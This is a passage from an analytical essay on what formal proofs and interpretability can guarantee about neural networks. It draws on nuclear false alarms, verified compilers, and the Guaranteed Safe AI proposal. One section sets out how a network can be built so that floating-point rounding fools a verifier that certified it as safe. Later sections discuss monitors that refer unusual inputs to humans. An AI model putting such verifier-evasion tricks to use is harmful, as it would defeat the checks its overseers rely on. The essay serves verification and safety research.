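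They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well with everything else fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

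The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The circuit's components have 41 connections in total, so a proof that the circuit determines the answer would have to bound the effect of the other 32, along with anything the rest of the network adds to the output. Gao and colleagues didn't attempt such a proof, and they accept that fixing the other units at their averages is an imperfect test. They also found that only some of the units kept the same meaning across all the training text.

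Their best evidence comes from another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detections over all the preceding text. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted two failures. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average enough that the model treats it as flat. The complete model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists.

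A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A single weight is usually hard to explain because it can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models can be both better at prediction and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have begun training sparse models whose activations can be translated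 into those of an existing ordinary model. In two early trials, changing one unit in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction, though less strongly in the second trial.

A network that only classifies radar echoes could be small enough to make a thousandfold increase practical, but Wentworth's proposed system could not, because it also has to predict newspapers and satellite pictures.

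## What warning systems and verified software show about proofs

A proof about a network's units covers only part of the system that people rely on. Sensors supply the network's inputs, a processor carries out its arithmetic, and cables carry its output to a screen. Three nuclear false alarms after 1960 began in different parts of warning systems. Enough is known about their causes to ask whether a proof would have prevented each one.

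### A simulated raid on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents from the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Smith repeats that version, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that the exact failure could not be reproduced. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

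None of the four claims failed here. The computers reported a mass raid because the data described one. If a simulator feeds the missile detector the input (0.8, 0.9), the alarm sounds, which is the right output for that input. A certificate about the network can't prevent this false alarm, because a real missile could have produced the same numbers.

A proof that no path led from the test software to the live display might have helped, if engineers could have produced one. NORAD instead separated the two physically by building a $16 million test facility away from its headquarters, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

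### A 46-cent chip

NORAD's computers continually sent messages to other command centres to test the lines. Each message had the form of a missile warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains why the officers doubted the numbers. The radars and satellites, whose signals appeared on the same boards as the computer's count, showed nothing. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false figures. Technicians then changed the program to catch a repeat of the error, but the same fault caused another alert three days later.

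This was a failure of use, because the number on the display depended on a broken part when it should have depended only on what the sensors had detected. But a proof of use for the program would still have been valid, because the program did not specify any 2s and the machine had stopped following it.

Engineers can extend a proof to cover some hardware faults. Suppose each message contains three digits for the number of missiles and a fourth that equals the last digit of the sum of the first three. Changing any one of the first three digits changes the sum by between 1 and 9, so its last digit no longer matches the fourth digit. Changing only the fourth digit also produces a mismatch. The receiver therefore always detects a single wrong digit. But a faulty chip can change more than one digit, and the proof doesn't cover that case. If a fault turns 000 0 into 200 2, for example, the message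 passes the check.

### Sunlight on clouds

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to advise his superiors whether the warning was real. Chatham House, a British policy institute, traces the alarm to sunlight that reached the satellite's infrared sensors. According to the AI Incident Database, the sunlight had reflected off the tops of clouds.

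The sensors were supposed to detect missile launches, but they also detected bright reflections. Their signal did not always mean a launch, the same problem that had led BMEWS to report the moon as missiles. A proof that the warning depended only on the infrared signal would have been true, but it would not have prevented the false alarm.

Petrov's console also gave the warning the highest grade of reliability, and when he checked the readings from other satellites, they agreed with the first. According to Chatham House, the grade made him suspicious, because he thought such a high grade was not technically possible under those conditions. He also thought that five missiles were too few for a first strike, and he had no confirmation from radar. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds at 50/50.

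| Alarm | Cause | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Meaning |
| 1979 | Simulated attack data on live computers | None |
| 1980 | A component that changed zeros to 2s | Use, in the machine but not in the program |
| 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Meaning |

GAO similarly distinguished between kinds of failure. Its auditors thought that NORAD could have prevented the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. They were less hopeful about two other false alarms. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise included real missile launches, and the projected path of one missile seemed to end in the United States. GAO said such false reports could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

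### A compiler with a proof

None of those warning systems had a proof of correctness, so they show only what a proof might have done. Some later software had one, and other researchers have looked for bugs in that software.

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, proved that its translation preserves the program's behaviour, and they used software to check each step of the proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated every program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler's translation gave a different result from the others, that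 compiler was probably wrong.

In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's bugs came from parts that the proof did not cover. They spent about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations in its verified core and found none of the kind they had found in the corresponding parts of the other compilers.

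This comparison of compilers is unusually good evidence that a proof makes a practical difference. Butler and Finelli had argued that no experiment could show whether verified software is more reliable at failure rates of one in a billion. Ordinary compilers fail often enough to compare with a verified one, and testing kept finding a kind of error in them that the proof had removed from the verified compiler.

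One of the remaining CompCert bugs arose because the proof was valid for a formal description of the PowerPC processor that differed slightly from the real one. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a certain number. The description left out that limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction whose number did not fit. Another program, which turns the compiler's output into its final form, caught the mistake.

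### Bugs at the edges

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run on several computers at once. The developers had proved that these systems would stay consistent when messages arrive late or a computer stops.

Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected each system to its network and storage. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although protocol bugs are common even in mature systems without proofs. The researchers then built a toolkit to test the parts where they had found bugs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

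An engineer with a certificate for a neural network should probably look in the same places. Suppose she has proved that the missile detector relies on h1 alone for echoes up to 0.9, and another team then replaces the radar's receiver with one that reads 10 percent higher. An object at (0.85, 0.2) used to give y = 0.05 and no alarm. It now reaches the network as (0.935, 0.2), where h1 is 0.135 and 5·h2 is 0.175, so the output is 0.31 and the alarm sounds. The certificate is still correct, but the input is outside the region it covers, and only a check in the code around the network would reveal this.

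### Arithmetic that rounds

A proof may also fail to cover the processor's rounding errors, which many verifiers ignore. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to attack networks that verifiers had declared robust. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then searched for small changes that did alter it, and found some.

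That attack needs a case close to the boundary, so a wide margin should protect against it. Their second attack is harder to rule out, because they designed the network to mislead an incomplete verifier. For example, suppose the missile detector's network adds 16,777,216 to the closing speed x2 and subtracts it in the next layer, before using x2. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, and a verifier can prove that the missile at (0.8, 0.9) gives y = 0.7, far above the threshold of 0.25.

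In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 therefore leaves it unchanged after rounding, and the subtraction gives 0. As a result, h1 is 0, just as it would be if nothing were approaching, and the alarm does not sound. The proof's margin of 0.45 did not prevent this error.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these. The attack matters more if whoever supplies the network has a reason to deceive whoever checks it. The known remedy is for the verifier to model the rounding or allow for the largest error it could cause. This makes the proof harder, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee unusual events in the outside world.

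### What Smith's argument excludes

Smith explains the difference by separating two relationships. The first is between a program and the simplified model that engineers use to write both the program and its specification, and a proof concerns only this relationship. The second is between the model and the world, and in 1985 Smith thought nobody had a theory of it. He adds that simulations have the same limit because engineers build them from the same model.

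Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into two factors, where the specification requires only that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, runs it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the specification then forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Both proofs are valid, but each specification leaves out something its writer took for granted. Smith would therefore replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He still thinks such proofs are useful, mainly because trying to write one exposes muddled thinking about the model.

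Software safety researcher Nancy Leveson holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements," as quoted by the blogger egdaylight, who links her argument to Smith's. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 fit this view well. The June 1980 alarm fits it less well because a part broke, although a requirement to check outgoing messages would have limited the damage.

The most careful objection comes from Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*. He accepts that requirements are the weak point, but denies that every specification rests on a distorted model of the world. He argues that a description can omit details and still be true, as "The jacket is red" can be true without mentioning the jacket's size. He also argues that if people could reach the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. Since they sometimes can, they must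 have some access to the world itself, and in some cases a specification could describe it directly.

Ladkin therefore thinks that what a proof can achieve depends on the requirement. If the requirement is purely mathematical, the proof can cover everything down to the hardware. To allow for hardware failure, he has the engineers prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or P", where P is the behaviour they want. If P then fails, they know that a part needs replacing. The proved statement would have been true and quite useful in June 1980.

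Ladkin places missile warning among the systems whose requirements nobody can ascertain precisely, so he and Smith hardly disagree about Thule. Their dispute is more useful for separating claims about formal objects from claims about the physical world. CompCert's proof worked so well because its requirement concerns two formal languages, and the PowerPC bug arose where one of those languages had to match a physical chip. "The alarm depends only on h1" suits proof because it concerns a network's weights, while "h1 is high when missiles are approaching" is a claim about the physical world, the kind Smith had in mind.

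Researchers in program verification say they never promised more than this. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform on a physical machine. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues replied that he was attacking a parody. They said he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee, and that many technical papers stated the limits carefully. Fetzer answered that he had cited work by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra that contained the idea, if not the phrase.

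Leveson was one of the ten people who signed the letter. Her later criticism is consistent with the letter, which defends verification as one contribution to trustworthy systems and welcomes discussion of its defects. Hoare said in 1996 that failures in large programs had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, and that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research was meant to solve.

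### Putting the world into the proof

If proofs fail because the model of the world is wrong, one response is to write the model down so that people can check it too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

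Smith's point applies to this guarantee, which is explicitly "relative to the world model." The proposal addresses this by quantifying the error. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Critics can also inspect an explicit model and compare its predictions with observations, which they can't easily do with assumptions that exist only in an engineer's head.

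A small calculation shows what the final number depends on. Suppose the verifier proves that, if the world model is adequate, the chance of a false alarm on any day is at most one in a million. Suppose also that the model has a 1 percent chance of being inadequate in some way that matters. The most that anyone can then claim is

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001.

The 1 percent term makes up almost all of the bound, so even a better verifier that reduced the first term to zero would barely change the total. To reduce the 1 percent term, the engineers need evidence about the world. The 1 percent estimate is itself a judgement that they cannot derive from a theorem.

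In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that such models are achievable for the dangers people most want to exclude. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, while descriptions of the physical world are approximations. Even if the physical laws were known perfectly, prediction would require detailed measurements of the current state of things like living bodies, which nobody can obtain. He also points out that a proof about a machine's design can't show that the machine a buyer receives matches the design, so someone still has to inspect it.

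These are strong objections to a guarantee about everything an advanced AI might do, but they are weaker in a narrow setting with well-understood physics. For example, astronomers could predict the moon's position very accurately long before 1960, so a world model that included the moon would have handled it easily. Nobody thought to include it, and more precision elsewhere in the model would not have helped.

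### When the concept stops fitting

Even a complete model can go out of date, and Wentworth accepts in *The Moonrise Problem* that his proposed theorems would not prevent this. Once intermediate vehicles fill the gap between cars and trucks, the theorems would guarantee only that capable models keep using the two labels for older vehicles. For the new ones, he relies on the system to detect that the labels no longer fit and call a human.

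He doesn't say how the detection would work, and the obvious signal, the model's confidence in its answer, is misleading. Suppose cars weigh about 1.5 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and trucks about 8 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 1. A new vehicle weighs 4 tonnes, which is 12.5 standard deviations from the average car and 4 from the average truck. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a model that has to choose between them will answer "truck" with almost complete certainty. The system should instead measure how unusual the vehicle is for each category.

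A monitor could flag anything at least 4 standard deviations from both averages. It would catch the new vehicle, but it would also flag about one ordinary vehicle in 16,000. At that rate, a monitor on a radar that takes one reading a second would call a human five or six times a day. A higher threshold would reduce the calls but miss the 4-tonne vehicle.

A real nuclear attack would be the most unusual event a warning system had ever recorded, so a good monitor would probably refer it to a human, as it would the moonrise. The system would then be reliable mainly on ordinary days. The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983 poses the opposite problem. The concept of a missile launch still applied that night, and the console reported high reliability, but the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. A monitor that checks whether a system's concepts still apply does not detect that a signal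 has stopped meaning what it should unless the input also looks unusual, and the sunlight evidently did not look unusual enough.

Calling a human helps only if that person has other evidence and time to use it. In June 1980 the officers could see at once that no sensor had detected anything. Petrov had less evidence, and Chatham House estimates that the Soviet side had between eight and fifteen minutes for checks. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards had worked well. The National Security Archive reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, because the same alarms might have ended worse during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

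### What aviation asks for

Civil aviation regulators have long approved software whose failure can kill people, and they now have to decide what evidence to accept about learned models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but does not yet cover more autonomous ones.

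Most of the evidence the guidance describes concerns data and behaviour. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, estimate how well the model will perform on new data, and test whether small disturbances upset its output. They also have to monitor whether the system has left its intended conditions, which is a practical version of Wentworth's call to a human. For the inside of the model, the requirement is explainability, meaning information that helps developers, users and accident investigators understand how the system reached its outputs. This is much looser than requiring a proof that the output depends on a particular representation.

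In a 2023 report on formal methods, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Verifiers can check that small disturbances don't change the estimate much, and that the estimate moves in the right direction as signs of damage grow. Both properties relate inputs to outputs, so a network can satisfy them whatever it represents internally. An engineer could prove a similar property of the missile detector, that a faster approach never lowers its output for any possible input, but the detector would still sound the alarm at moonrise.
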